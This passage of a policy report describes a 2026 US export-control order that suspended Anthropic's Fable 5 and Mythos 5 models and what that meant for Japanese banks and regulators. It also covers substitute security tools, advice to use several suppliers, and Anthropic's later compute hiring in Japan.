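On 12 June the US government demanded that Anthropic withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Anthropic tried to negotiate, and a few hours later the Commerce Department sent an export control order. *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* (新田 and 田邉, 2026), an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, calls the order the first use of US export controls to restrict access to an advanced AI model itself. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own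 foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Whether the danger justified this is disputed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The US government hadn't published its reasoning in detail. 新田 and 田邉 suspect that the government's quarrel with Anthropic over autonomous weapons also played a part, though they add that the government may have known things it didn't disclose.

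On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes as "trusted" firms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June.

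### What Japanese users had and lost

Japanese institutions had only just begun to use Mythos when the order came. At a press conference on 16 June, a reporter told Katayama that the government and some financial institutions could use it. She didn't dispute this, but said that testing had started sooner than in other countries and that Japan was still setting up a test environment. She therefore thought a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue", according to the Financial Services Agency. 新田 and 田邉 saw more disruption, and wrote that large banks had to rethink work processes they were still introducing.

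Japan had certainly lost access by 24 June. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, Katayama said that day that the Mythos service was "currently suspended" and that Bessent had told her it would return shortly.

It isn't clear why the order affected Japan's version. Hitachi's agreement was for the older Mythos Preview, and the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users of the preview, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. Japan seems to have been treated like ENISA. Either Japanese testers had already moved to Mythos 5, or Anthropic also withdrew the preview from some foreign partners.

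No source found gives a date for Japan's renewed access to Mythos. In August Anthropic opened another route, a scanning service called Claude Security. Its business customers can have Mythos 5 check their code and receive results such as suggested fixes, but can't use the model directly, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、「ミュトス 5」を脆弱性スキャンに開放* (2026). Japanese companies on an eligible plan could presumably use the service, with much less control than Glasswing partners have.

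The banks had other tools. OpenAI promised some Japanese financial institutions its GPT-5.5-Cyber model on 29 May, according to Mondo Visione's *OpenAI* (2026), and was supplying it by 24 June. That day Google offered the megabanks CodeMender, which finds flaws in code and writes fixes. Katayama liked that Google has data centres in Japan, because banks would not have to send their source code abroad.

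The practical damage from the suspension therefore looks small. But a bank that had already built its defences around Mythos would have been in much more trouble, with no warning. 新田 and 田邉 advise Japanese companies to plan for losing access to a model for political reasons. They recommend using several suppliers, preparing to switch to a substitute, and considering running models on their own or private systems for the most confidential work.

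Using several suppliers is sensible, but it mainly protects a company against an order aimed at one developer. All three tools offered to the megabanks were American, and OpenAI was supplying its model in coordination with the US government, so a wider order could have stopped all three. 新田 and 田邉 thought a one-off measure against Anthropic was the most likely outcome, and the return of Fable 5 in July is consistent with that view. Models that companies run themselves would avoid the problem, though they may be less capable. Katayama raised the possibility of open-source models from China, but said Japan would have to consider the risk of misuse.

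Japan also depended on the US government for information. Katayama worried that the three days Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were on the market might have increased the risk of attacks, and on 16 June she was still waiting for an official American explanation. Japan AISI was not yet equipped to determine whether the risk had increased. Anthropic had promised to cooperate, but it could do little about Japan's lack of access or information because the US government decided who could use the models and how much to disclose.

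### The anniversary and the computing plans

Cyberattacks were still a main concern when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, made his first visit to Japan in October 2026. On 13 October the ruling party's headquarters for AI and the digital society questioned him about attacks that use AI. Its head, Takuya Hirai, said AI had very probably played a part in recent cyberattacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取* (2026). A year before, Amodei had addressed what was probably an earlier form of the same body.

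The next day Clark and Tojo held a briefing for journalists at the Tokyo Station Hotel to mark the Japanese company's first anniversary. DeveloperZine's *Anthropic Japan設立から1年、サイバーセキュリティとフィジカルAIにおける日本での取り組みを推進* reports that Tojo reviewed the year and summed up his plan for the second as "widen" and "deepen". The main areas of work were cybersecurity and physical AI, and Hitachi was already a partner in both.

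Anthropic was also looking for a "Compute Country Lead, Japan" in Tokyo to coordinate a much larger project, bringing multiple gigawatts of computing capacity into operation, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Compute Country Lead, Japan for Multi-Gigawatt Remit*. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The lead would deal with government and industry and connect the work on sites, power, financing and construction, while managers in San Francisco would hire and supervise the specialists. Anthropic preferred Japanese nationals with contacts in public service and the energy sector. The advertisement shows an ambition but not an investment, since it named no sites, partners or construction dates.

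If Anthropic did build on this scale, it would invest far more than an office costs. Takaichi had told Amodei that she hoped for further investment, but there is no evidence that this led to the plan. Demand was straining Anthropic's infrastructure, which was reason enough to build. By June the company was advertising eight computing jobs across Australia and Japan, so Japan was part of a regional search. The investment Takaichi gave as an example was a development base, and a data centre can run Claude without anyone developing AI there.

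Data centres in Japan could let Anthropic offer banks a way to keep their source code in the country, which Katayama valued in Google. Local data centres would not have kept Mythos 5 running for Japanese users in June, because the American order applied to foreign nationals wherever the computers were.
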